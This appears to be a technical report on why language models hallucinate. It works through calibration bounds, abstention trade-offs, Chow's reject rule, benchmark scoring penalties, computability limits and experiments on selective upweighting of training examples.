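The paper gives no numerical example of delta with abstention, so the figures below are this report's own, derived from the definition. Suppose that in the training distribution 60 percent of birthday questions are answered with a date and 40 percent with IDK, in the same proportion for every person, and that the missing mass is 0.20. Call a person known if the training set gives their birthday and unknown otherwise. The missing mass is the share of questions about unknown people multiplied by 0.60, so that share is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third.

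| Model | Response about known people | Response about unknown people | Coverage | Overall error rate | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated fabricator | 60% correct date, 40% IDK | 60% random date, 40% IDK | 60% | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always IDK | IDK | IDK | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Reticent abstainer | 60% correct date, 40% IDK | IDK | 40% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Forthcoming abstainer | correct date | IDK | 67% | 0 | 0.47 |

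The calibrated fabricator gives each date for an unknown person a probability of 0.60/365, or 0.16 percent, which is below the cut-off. Its set A therefore consists of the correct dates for known people and IDK for everyone. The model and the training distribution both give these responses a total probability of 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.40 = 0.80, so delta is zero. The model guesses a date in 20 percent of all cases, and one guess in 365 is right, so its error rate is 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

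For the model that always says IDK, A contains only IDK. The model gives IDK a probability of 1 and the training distribution gives it 0.40, so delta is 0.60. This model is safe but useless. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), which studies limits on what any program can compute, also starts from the observation that a system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input. There too, the difficulty is to keep a large set of questions that the system is guaranteed to answer.

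The reticent abstainer matches the training distribution on known people and outputs IDK for all unknown people. Its set A is the same as the fabricator's. The training distribution still assigns that set probability 0.80, but the model now assigns it 1 because it puts no probability on random dates. Delta is 0.20, which equals the missing mass.

Few users would want a model that withholds 40 percent of the birthdays it has learned. The forthcoming abstainer gives every birthday it knows and says IDK only about unknown people. Its set A contains the correct dates for known people and IDK for unknown people. The training distribution assigns these responses a total probability of 2/3 × 0.60 + 1/3 × 0.40, or 0.53, and the model assigns them 1, so delta is 0.47. The bound requires only about 0.20 of this. The other 0.27 comes from the model answering questions about known people more often than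 its training text does.

The forthcoming abstainer outputs IDK in 33 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent in the training distribution. Yet it makes no errors, because it abstains where it would otherwise have guessed.

### Fewer errors, larger delta

Between the fabricator and the reticent abstainer lie models that guess about unknown people only some of the time. Let such a model replace a share s of the fabricator's guesses with IDK. Then:

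err = 0.20 × (1 − s) × 364/365

δ = 0.20 × s

If it replaces half of them, its error rate is just under 10 percent and its delta is 0.10. For every percentage point that the error rate falls, delta rises by almost exactly 0.01.

The theorem extends this trade-off to all models. Rearranged, it says:

δ ≥ sr − err − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N

A model with no errors must have a delta of at least the singleton rate, up to the small terms. Kalai and colleagues draw this conclusion for their general bound, and in the *Nature* article they write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, they repeat that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. The two statements are compatible because abstention counts as poor calibration in this mathematics. A model that abstains to get its error rate below the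 singleton rate is therefore also miscalibrated, so abstention and miscalibration are not separate ways around the bound.

This holds for facts that are hard to compute as well as for facts that are missing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that must decrypt messages without the key. If it cannot break the cipher and delta is small, nearly all its answers are wrong. A model that always replies IDK makes no errors, but its delta is 1 if the training text always supplies the decrypted message.

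A large delta does not show that a model abstains well. Suppose a model abstains as often as the training distribution does but gives 1 January whenever it answers a question about an unknown person. That date is now above the cut-off, and delta is about 0.20, the same as for the reticent abstainer, but the error rate is still 19.9 percent.

Extra abstention does not always increase delta. If the calibrated fabricator withholds known birthdays, so that it says IDK to 90 percent of questions about known people, both IDK and the correct birthday remain above the cut-off and delta stays at zero. The model now abstains on 73 percent of all questions and fabricates as often as before. A stricter definition of calibration, which compares the two distributions at every cut-off, would detect the change. At a cut-off of 50 percent, only IDK for known people is above the cut-off, and the gap is 0.33.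 The theorem's delta uses a single cut-off, where it increases if IDK replaces an even guess but not if IDK replaces a known answer.

The rescaling argument also holds with prompts, so a base model that abstains when asked about unknown people can lower its loss by guessing instead. Pretraining therefore discourages the useful kind of abstention.

### Confidence calibration can survive

The forthcoming abstainer has a delta of 0.47, but it can still estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose an examiner asks for its best guess at each birthday and the probability that the guess is right. For known people it gives 100 percent and is always right. For unknown people it gives 1/365, and over many questions it is right once in 365. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is zero.

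The result depends on what the examiner counts as confidence. Suppose the examiner uses the probability with which the model generates a date. The reticent abstainer then looks underconfident, because it assigns a known birthday a probability of only 60 percent, although that birthday is always right. The forthcoming abstainer assigns it 100 percent. On this measure, confidence calibration for known people improves as delta rises from 0.20 to 0.47.

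The forthcoming abstainer can also be behaviorally calibrated. At a confidence target of 50 or 90 percent, it answers about known people and abstains on the rest, as it should. At a target below 1/365, it should also guess about the rest, which it can do because the prompt states the target. (Kalai and colleagues reverse the inequality when they define the optimal behavior, so that the model would abstain above the target. The instruction they propose for the prompt has it right.) The reticent abstainer has a smaller delta but is not behaviorally calibrated, because it withholds answers it is sure of.

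So by the theorem, a model without errors cannot have generative calibration, but the example shows that it can still have the other two kinds. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that the confidence calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, does not track hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always reports 0 percent confidence has no calibration error, although it hallucinates every time. A model that is always right and always reports 0 percent confidence has the largest possible calibration error, although it never hallucinates.

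Selective abstention is harder on real questions than in the birthday example. In that example, the model's chance of being right is either 1 or 1/365, so any reasonable confidence threshold separates the two groups. On real questions, the chance can take many values in between, and good calibration does not guarantee that a threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 75 percent confidence in every answer and is right three times in four is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold that removes its errors also removes its correct answers.

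*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates the problem with simulated data for a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25 percent of the time. Reducing its hallucination rate to 5 percent by abstaining means discarding 52 percent of its correct answers. The paper calls the ability to separate right from wrong answers "discrimination". The forthcoming abstainer has this ability in full, while real models have it in part.

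### Why random IDK examples are not enough

The *Nature* article reports that its analysis contradicts the conjecture that error-free training data with abstentions would resolve most hallucinations. It calls the conjecture natural, and adding more IDK to the training text does look like an obvious remedy if base models imitate that text.

The birthday example shows why. Suppose a developer doubles the size of the training set by adding IDK examples, with prompts picked at random from the usual mix. The share of training questions that are answered falls from 60 percent to 30. The training set contains the same birthdays as before, so a third of questions still concern unknown people. A calibrated model correctly answers 30 percent of questions about known people and guesses an answer to 30 percent of questions about unknown people.

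| | Original training data | With random IDK added |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 30% |
| Correct answers, share of all questions | 40% | 20% |
| Overall error rate | 19.9% | 10% |
| Selective error rate | 33% | 33% |

The overall error rate halves, and the singleton rate also falls, from 20 to 10 percent, because the training set is twice as large but contains the same number of singletons. But the model also gives half as many correct answers, and any date it gives is as likely to be false as before, because random IDK teaches it to answer less often about everyone. Replacing existing answers with IDK instead of adding examples would be worse, since the training set would contain fewer birthdays.

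IDK would have to appear on the prompts that the model cannot answer, but nothing in ordinary text makes it appear there. Writers say "I don't know" because of their own ignorance, which has little to do with what a particular training set lacks. For questions that nobody answers, α_c is zero, so a calibrated model always abstains and they add nothing to the missing mass. The missing mass consists entirely of questions that the training distribution sometimes answers but whose answers did not appear in the sample, and nobody can mark these questions in advance.

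After pretraining, a developer can look for the unknown people. If the developer then builds a second training set that gives IDK for exactly those people, a model that imitates this set makes no errors about them and is calibrated to the set. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that abstention rates do not depend on which answers the first training set contained. The model's delta, measured against the original text, is still at least about 0.20.

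*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) describes a method of this kind that uses the model's own token probabilities, without correctness labels, to choose which facts to train abstention on. The paper attributes the resulting drop in hallucination to calibration, which seems to contradict the theorem unless "calibration" there means that the model abstains when it is uncertain. In the Arbitrary Facts model, the same training would raise delta.

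Because the method depends on its signal, it misses facts the model is confidently wrong about. The paper also reports trouble with rare entities, where hallucination is concentrated. In the birthday example, this would be a model that strongly favours one date for an unknown person. It would still give that date even if it were trained to abstain when unsure.

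## Theory: what abstaining costs and when it pays

In the birthday example, a model that says IDK about unknown people gives up almost nothing, because a guess would be right only once in 365 tries. Most real questions fall somewhere between a known birthday and an unknown one. A model that abstains when it has a 60 percent chance of being right avoids a possible error but gives up a probable right answer. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and engineers worked out how to calculate this long before language models existed.

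### Chow's reject rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters on documents such as cheques. Such a machine can reject a character instead of guessing, and Chow looked for the design with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a general relation between the two rates.

Under Chow's rule, the machine calculates the probability of each possible reading of a character. It accepts the most probable reading if its probability reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects the character.

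The threshold depends on the costs. Suppose a misread digit costs a bank 10 dollars, and a rejected digit costs 1 dollar because a clerk has to read it. Accepting a reading that has probability p of being right costs 10 × (1 − p) dollars on average. This is less than 1 dollar only if p is above 0.9, so the threshold should be 0.9.

No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. Suppose a rule accepts a reading that is 40 percent likely to be right and rejects one that is 60 percent likely to be right. Swapping the two decisions keeps the rejection rate the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2. Such a swap is always possible unless the rule already accepts the most probable readings.

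This argument assumes that the machine's probability estimates are correct. If they are off, Chow's rule may no longer be the best one, and separate thresholds for different classes of character can improve the trade-off. For the argument to apply to a language model, the model's confidence must be calibrated.

### Ten questions and a risk-coverage curve

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener analysed the same trade-off in 2010 under the name selective classification. A risk-coverage curve plots the trade-off, with coverage on the horizontal axis and the selective error rate, or risk, on the vertical axis. Each threshold gives one point on the curve.

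Suppose a model with accurate confidence faces ten questions. Its chances of being right are 99, 95, 91, 80, 70, 60, 40, 30, 20 and 15 percent. It answers the questions in that order and stops at some point.

| Questions answered | Confidence in the last one | Expected right answers | Expected wrong answers | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 1.94 | 0.06 | 3% |
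| 3 | 91% | 2.85 | 0.15 | 5% |
| 4 | 80% | 3.65 | 0.35 | 9% |
| 5 | 70% | 4.35 | 0.65 | 13% |
| 6 | 60% | 4.95 | 1.05 | 18% |
| 7 | 40% | 5.35 | 1.65 | 24% |
| 8 | 30% | 5.65 | 2.35 | 29% |
| 9 | 20% | 5.85 | 3.15 | 35% |
| 10 | 15% | 6.00 | 4.00 | 40% |

At first, abstaining removes more errors than right answers. If the model abstains on the four questions it is least likely to get right, it avoids 2.95 expected errors and loses 1.05 expected right answers. Abstaining on three more avoids only 0.90 expected errors and loses 2.10 expected right answers.

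Abstaining on a question with confidence p gives up, on average, p right answers and avoids 1 − p wrong ones. Each avoided error therefore means losing p/(1 − p) right answers, which is 1.5 at 60 percent confidence, 4 at 80 percent, and 19 at 95 percent. A developer who wants a very low error rate from a model with middling confidence has to give up many right answers.

The table also illustrates a result from Chow's 1970 paper, that if the model's confidence is accurate, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates alone, without an answer key. When the threshold rises past 60 percent, the model abstains on another 10 percent of the questions, each of which had a 40 percent chance of being answered wrong, so the overall error rate must fall by 4 percentage points, from 10.5 to 6.5 percent.

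If a calibrated model were 60 percent confident in its answer to each of the ten questions, the curve would be flat at 40 percent error. A developer can use calibrated confidence to set the threshold, but the loss from abstaining depends on how widely the model's chances of being right vary across questions.

### Why ordinary grading discourages abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues (2025, Observation 1) show that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer.

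A binary grader scores every response 0 or 1, giving 0 to every form of IDK and 1 to at least one other response. The proof represents the model's uncertainty about which responses score 1 as a probability distribution over possible graders. The expected score of a response is then its probability of scoring 1, which is zero for IDK. Every possible grader gives 1 to at least one other response, so the probabilities for those responses add up to at least 1. There are finitely many of them, so at least one has a probability above zero, and that response has a higher expected score than IDK.

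For an unknown birthday, the best guess has an expected score of at least 1/365, while IDK scores zero. The advantage is tiny, but a wrong guess carries no penalty. Models that search the web also gain by guessing whenever the search fails.

Observation 1 is about scores and does not show how developers train models. To connect it with hallucination, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by benchmark scores. They compare a model that always signals its uncertainty correctly with an otherwise similar one that always guesses, and the second scores higher on most tests.

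Kalai and colleagues report in *Nature* that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers 20.6 percent correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy even though it answers 76.8 percent of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, which abstains on 63.2 percent. Deducting a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

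GPT-5-mini's accuracy was lower because it abstained, not because it had less knowledge. With a prompt that removed the penalty for errors and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

To see how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each use their own benchmark. The four leaderboards contain ten different benchmarks in total.

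| Method of grading | Benchmarks | Credit for IDK |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Match with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Check that the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Software tests on a proposed fix | SWE-bench | None |
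| Ten-point scale applied by language models | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks use binary grading. WildBench, the exception, may also favour guessing. Its scale gives 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user, which is probably how a grader would treat IDK, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors.

The count covers only the most visible benchmarks. HELM as a whole includes hundreds of evaluations, and some give credit for abstaining. One on its safety leaderboard asks who probably planted a bomb when the text says only that a Christian and a Muslim fled the scene, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The count also includes tests where factual ignorance is a minor issue. A typical IFEval task is to write a summary of more than 300 words without commas, which gives a model little reason to answer IDK.

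Several research groups have built tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that more of these would help. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening every reply with "Certainly". Developers can remove that habit with one dedicated test, because dropping the word does not affect a model's results elsewhere. Abstaining lowers a model's score on nearly every other benchmark, so a developer who uses it to improve the hallucination score loses points on the main scoreboards. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they therefore call for changes to those scoreboards.

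### The penalty that makes abstaining pay

The remedy applies Chow's reasoning to a test. Let a right answer score 1, IDK score 0, and a wrong answer score −L. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the examiner wants the model to answer only above a confidence target t, the penalty has to satisfy t = L/(1 + L), which gives:

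L = t/(1 − t)

This is also the number of right answers a model gives up for each error it avoids on the risk-coverage curve. At the target, the points a model expects to gain by answering equal the points it expects to lose.

For targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9. The September 2025 text of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2. That would put the break-even point at two thirds, so a model with 70 percent confidence would gain 0.10 points on average by ignoring the instruction and answering. With the correct penalty of 3, it would lose 0.20 points. The *Nature* version gives the penalty as 3. It does not use the term behavioral calibration, but it correctly states the rule that a model should abstain below the stated threshold.

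The scores below are for the ten questions in the earlier example.

| Questions answered | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | **6.00** | 2.00 | −6.00 | −30.00 |
| Best six | 4.95 | **3.90** | 1.80 | −4.50 |
| Best four | 3.65 | 3.30 | **2.60** | 0.50 |
| Best three | 2.85 | 2.70 | 2.40 | **1.50** |

Each column has a different winner, so a model that isn't given the penalty cannot do best in all of them. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the penalty stated in the prompt, a format the *Nature* article calls an open rubric. Some exams for people already work this way. India's engineering and medical entrance exams deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and the instructions include this rule.

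An examiner can get the same effect without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for IDK and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this into the penalty version. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version in their experiments because it is easier to explain. If IDK earns 75 percent of the credit, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

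A test that varies the target also rewards accurate confidence. Suppose the examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1 and gives t points for IDK. A model that acts as if its confidence were c answers whenever t is below c. If its true chance of being right is p, its expected score is:

p × c + (1 − c²)/2

The average score is highest when c = p. A model that overstates or understates its chances loses (c − p)²/2 points on average, which is half the penalty under the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts. Doing well on such a test therefore requires confidence calibration, even though the model departs from generative calibration whenever it replaces an even guess with IDK.

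### Whether stated penalties change what developers would choose

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They applied a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

On the ordinary test, the method reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, with accuracy falling from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36 percent for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, from 0 to 9.

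The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of stating the penalty, for two reasons. First, with a penalty of 1, the method also raised scores on the ordinary prompts, which did not mention scoring. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Applying the penalty was enough to reward the method there, even without stating it. Second, when the stated penalty was zero, the researchers used a different version of the method, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The accuracy gains of one or two points in that case came from choosing between two attempts.

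The main benefit of an open rubric is that a cautious model can still compete on accuracy by guessing when instructed to in the prompt. This works only if models adjust their answers to the stated penalty, which is a separate empirical question.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no grading scheme can eliminate hallucination. Their argument uses computability theory and applies to a formal world in which language models are computable functions.

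The standard argument of this kind uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H always answered it correctly with yes or no. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H outputs "yes", and stops if H outputs "no". Either way H is wrong about D, so no program can answer every such question correctly.

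Kalai and colleagues reply with the program described earlier, which combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs IDK for everything else. This program is computable and never hallucinates. In a talk on their work, Vempala likewise says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different systems. The halting argument applies to a system that must give a definite answer to every question, while the database program may decline to answer. But it declines nearly every question, so the reply does not show how much an error-free system could answer.

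Kalai and colleagues also cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) on a related trade-off in text generation. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

### How much an error-free system can answer

Takuma Imamura examines the coverage question in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026). In his setting, a system must respond to each yes-or-no question in finite time with yes, no or an abstention. A hallucination is a wrong yes or no. The system is sound if it never hallucinates, and it covers a set of questions if it answers yes or no to every question in the set.

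The result depends on pairs of sets that no program can separate. In a standard example, A is the set of programs that output 0 and stop when run on their own code, and B is the set of programs that output 1 and stop. Running a program from either set for long enough shows which set it belongs to. The system is asked whether a given program, run on its own code, will never output 1. The right answer is yes for every program in A and no for every program in B.

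Suppose a system F is sound and covers both sets. Then it outputs yes for every program in A and no for every program in B, and it may abstain on all others, such as those that never stop. We can use F to write a program D that takes the code of any program, runs F on the question about it, and outputs 1 if F outputs yes and 0 if F outputs anything else.

Now run D on its own code:

- If F outputs yes about D, then D outputs 1. D therefore belongs to B, and F should have output no.
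- If F outputs no or abstains, then D outputs 0. D therefore belongs to A, and F should have output yes.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so F cannot exist. A system that never hallucinates must abstain on infinitely many programs in A or B, even though a patient user could find the answer for each one. If it abstained on only finitely many, a programmer could supply the missing answers in a table and obtain F, which cannot exist.

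Imamura proves this in a more general form. If a system is sound and has full coverage, the questions it answers yes to separate the two sets, whatever those sets are. So if no program can separate them, no program can be such a system. He does not claim a new theorem of computability theory, since the existence of inseparable sets is a classical result.

A system allowed to run forever on some questions could avoid the obstacle in this example by running each program and waiting for a 0 or a 1. It would never respond about programs that do not stop. But Imamura shows that the same obstacle arises for harder pairs of sets, whose members a program could list only using a device that solves the halting problem.

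His main application is to formal mathematical theories that are consistent, have a computable list of axioms, and are strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. For any such theory, no program that always responds can answer yes to every statement the theory proves and no to every statement it refutes, even if the program may abstain on statements the theory neither proves nor refutes. The result does not extend to weaker theories such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for which a program can decide every statement correctly.

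The theorem concerns worst cases in infinite sets of questions, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate how often real models hallucinate. It does not limit coverage for birthdays, because there are finitely many people and a table of their birthdays could answer every question without error. The obstacle for birthdays is that the training data do not contain the whole table, which is what the calibration bounds measure.

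### Whether users would accept the abstentions

Even if scoring rewards abstention, users might dislike a model that often says "I don't know". Imamura cites a 2024 study by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria in which many users preferred falsehoods, either confident or unmarked, to explicit admissions of ignorance. He also cites research on sycophancy suggesting that human ratings sometimes favour convincing answers over true ones. Training on such ratings could push a model back towards guessing.

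Abstaining also makes a model less useful. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two thirds of the SimpleQA questions. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by IBM Think, the company's news site, that a model that says IDK to everything is not very useful. She also said better evaluations should help developers decide where between the extremes a model should be.

One reply is that the right amount of abstention depends on the stakes. Kalai and colleagues compare an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an overestimate of how much weight a lift can carry. A confidence target lets the same model guess freely in the first case and abstain in the second. But they concede that users rarely state a target, so developers have to choose a default. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong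 one, but they don't specify the size of the gaps, which is needed to set the target.

Another reply is that a model can also express uncertainty by hedging, leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant, instead of answering IDK. Hedged answers keep some of the information that IDK discards. However, Kalai and colleagues caution that some users ignore warnings of low confidence, and for them withholding the answer may be safer.

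User preferences are probably the more serious difficulty for the proposal. Stated penalties can remove cautious models' disadvantage on leaderboards, but they don't change which of two competing products users choose. A study of immediate preferences doesn't show whether people would still prefer the confident falsehood after learning that it was false and that acting on it had harmed them.

### Rewarding IDK during pretraining

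Pretraining creates the pressure to guess, so a developer might try to reduce it by penalising IDK less than a wrong next-token prediction during pretraining. Vempala told IBM Think that this was possible but might have undesirable side effects. Researchers do not fully understand why next-token prediction with log-loss works so well for generating whole documents, so they cannot tell whether changing the objective would make models worse overall.

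A discount for IDK could also encourage the model to abstain where it isn't missing any facts. In a test, low confidence means that the model probably doesn't know the answer, but in ordinary text the next token is often hard to predict only because a sentence can continue in many valid ways. Penalties applied in post-training avoid this problem because the developer can restrict them to questions that have definite answers.

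## Experiments that make models miscalibrated on purpose

A developer can also reduce fabrication without abstention by making the model produce known facts more often than they appear in its training distribution. Repeating some training examples has this effect, and so does adjusting the settings that control how the trained model selects words.

The main experiment on repetition is in Miao and Kearns's *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, released in 2025 and published in revised form in February 2026. For the published version, they trained bigram models on 10,000 film facts and fine-tuned transformers on biographies. Repeating about 5 percent of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40 percent. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations, and accuracy did not change.

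### Setting the monofact rate

A bigram model predicts each item from the one before it. In the 2025 version, a film fact is a list of six items (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year), and the model writes new lists one item at a time. A list counts as a hallucination if it is not among the true facts, which include facts the model did not see in training.

To control the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns gave each of 20,000 true facts a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, then drew 5,000 training examples from the resulting collection. The shape parameter γ determines how unequal the copy counts are. The chance that a fact gets more than x times the minimum number of copies is 1/x^γ. With γ = 1, one fact in ten gets more than ten times the minimum, and with γ = 4, only one in 10,000 does. When γ is small, a few facts therefore make up much of the training set, and few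 facts appear exactly once.

Hallucination rose roughly in line with the monofact rate, from about zero to 45 percent as the monofact rate went from zero to 80 percent. At the upper end, a calibrated model would have had to hallucinate much more than 45 percent of the time, so these models were probably miscalibrated before anyone repeated an example. Direct measurements support this, since miscalibration was low only where the monofact rate was low. When the researchers drew the copies from a Gaussian distribution instead, the monofact rate stayed between 70 and 90 percent, and its correlation with hallucination was much weaker.

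The 2025 version also includes a test on Google's Gemini. Miao and Kearns put more than 1,000 invented statements in the prompt and had Gemini generate statements of the same kind. Hallucination again increased with the monofact rate under the Pareto distribution, but showed no relationship with it under the Gaussian. Each statement contained random digits and a random string of characters, so Gemini could produce a true one almost only by copying. The test therefore measures how often Gemini copied. Miao and Kearns did not repeat examples as a treatment in this test.

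Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that follow-up empirical work largely corroborates the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. The inequality itself is proved, but experiments can add evidence that actual hallucination rates move with the minimum it sets. So far, that evidence comes mostly from small models and artificial data.

### Selective upweighting

Miao and Kearns call their treatment selective upweighting. In the bigram version, they choose k training examples after training, add one to the model's count for each example's first item and for each of its transitions, and rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. This produces the same model as including those examples twice in the training data.

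They increased k in steps from 312 to all 5,000 examples. Miscalibration jumped at the first step and stayed high. It then gradually returned to its starting level as k approached 5,000, because doubling every count leaves the proportions unchanged. Hallucination fell by up to half in this early version, with the largest reductions at high monofact rates.

For example, a training set might contain two films that share only their genre. Film A is a drama from 1994, and film B is a drama from 2003. A bigram model gets everything right up to the word "drama", but then it no longer has access to the title and picks either year. The table assumes that the two films are the only facts and are equally frequent in the training distribution.

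| Copies in training | A with the right year | B with the right year | False statements | Mis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Two of A, one of B | 44.4% | 11.1% | 44.4% | 0.44 |
| Ten of A, one of B | 82.6% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 0.49 |
| Two of each | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

The model fabricates less because most of its output is about film A and because it now assigns a higher probability to film A's year. It has gained no information about film B. The chance that it answers wrongly when asked for film B's year rises from 50 percent to 67 percent with two copies of A, and to 91 percent with ten.

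In the film experiment, Miao and Kearns measured hallucination only in statements whose subject the model had chosen, not in answers to questions. A transformer can look back at the title, so repeating film A in training should do less harm to its answers about film B. To measure that harm, one would need to fix the subject in the prompt and compute error rates separately for repeated and unrepeated facts.

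The models in these experiments also could not abstain when they did not know a fact, so the results do not show whether repetition would help a system that can say IDK. Each fact had a fixed set of slots to fill, which makes hallucination easy to count, but ordinary documents contain overlapping claims, hedges and several ways of saying the same thing.

### Polarity

Miao and Kearns found that the direction of miscalibration, which they call "polarity", matters more than the size. Upweighting makes the model overconfident in facts it has seen, which reduces fabrication. The reckless model in the earlier four-model example is miscalibrated in the other direction and fabricates more.

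In the two-film example, the size of a change in Mis is a poor guide to the change in false statements, even when the direction is right. Going from two copies of film A to ten raises Mis only from 0.44 to 0.49 but reduces false statements from 44 to 17 percent. The earlier jump in Mis from zero to 0.44 is partly a result of how Mis groups statements. With one copy of each film, the model gives all four possible statements the same probability, so averaging hides that half of them are false. One extra copy of film A splits the statements into separate groups, and the error then shows up in Mis. The sharp rise that Miao and Kearns saw at their first step may have a similar cause.

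Privacy research offers some evidence about the harmful direction. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single example. A smaller privacy budget, ε, means stronger protection. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an older open model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles from their titles. They used an automated judge to measure what share of the claims the original article supported.

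On 124 articles about AI topics that postdate GPT-J's pretraining data, the average score was 37.7 percent without privacy noise, 33.8 percent at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9 percent. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant on these articles, though it was on a set of science articles. Human annotators also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text. The noise spread the model's next-token probability more evenly across candidates.

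This fits the polarity account, but privacy noise also stops a model from learning facts, so the flattening may not be what caused the errors. The private models also tended to repeat the same false claims, which would not be expected from simple flattening. On the science articles, the private model at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from log-loss, but a smaller share of the claims in its text was supported.

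### A bound with KL divergence

Computing Mis requires the true distribution p. Miao and Kearns knew it for their film facts because they had built it themselves, but nobody knows it for text from the web. In the published version, they therefore derive an empirical form of the bound, in which a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the place of Mis. They calculate it over bins, the same kind of groups that Kalai and Vempala use. If q(B) is the observed share of bin B and g(B) is the model's share, the standard formula is:

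KL(q‖g) = Σ q(B) × ln(q(B) / g(B))

The KL divergence is zero when the shares agree in every bin. The distance in the original theorem is at most √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. Suppose two bins have observed shares of 50 and 50 percent and model shares of 60 and 40. The distance is 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.020, and √(KL/2) is 0.101. Subtracting 0.101 from the monofact rate gives a valid minimum, apart from the small terms and sampling error. Subtracting 0.020 would give a higher minimum than the theorem supports, so a bound that uses the divergence without the square root needs experimental justification. Miao and Kearns report that their empirical bound is workable in practice.

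As with delta, an auditor should estimate the observed shares from documents that the model has not trained on. If a model reproduces its training documents in their exact proportions, its divergence measured against those documents is zero. With a monofact rate of 20 percent, the bound would then give a minimum hallucination rate of 20 percent, even though the model never hallucinates.

Like Mis, the KL divergence is never negative, so it doesn't indicate polarity. To know whether an intervention helps, a developer has to measure separately how much probability the model gives to unseen statements.

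### Miscalibration or better memory

Repetition could reduce hallucination simply because a model remembers what it has read several times. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying how models acquire knowledge, summarises the research and calls the link between repetition and extractable memorisation the most widely corroborated result in the field. Larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) hypothesises that models invent fewer citations in areas where papers are highly cited, because the training data repeat those papers' details more often.

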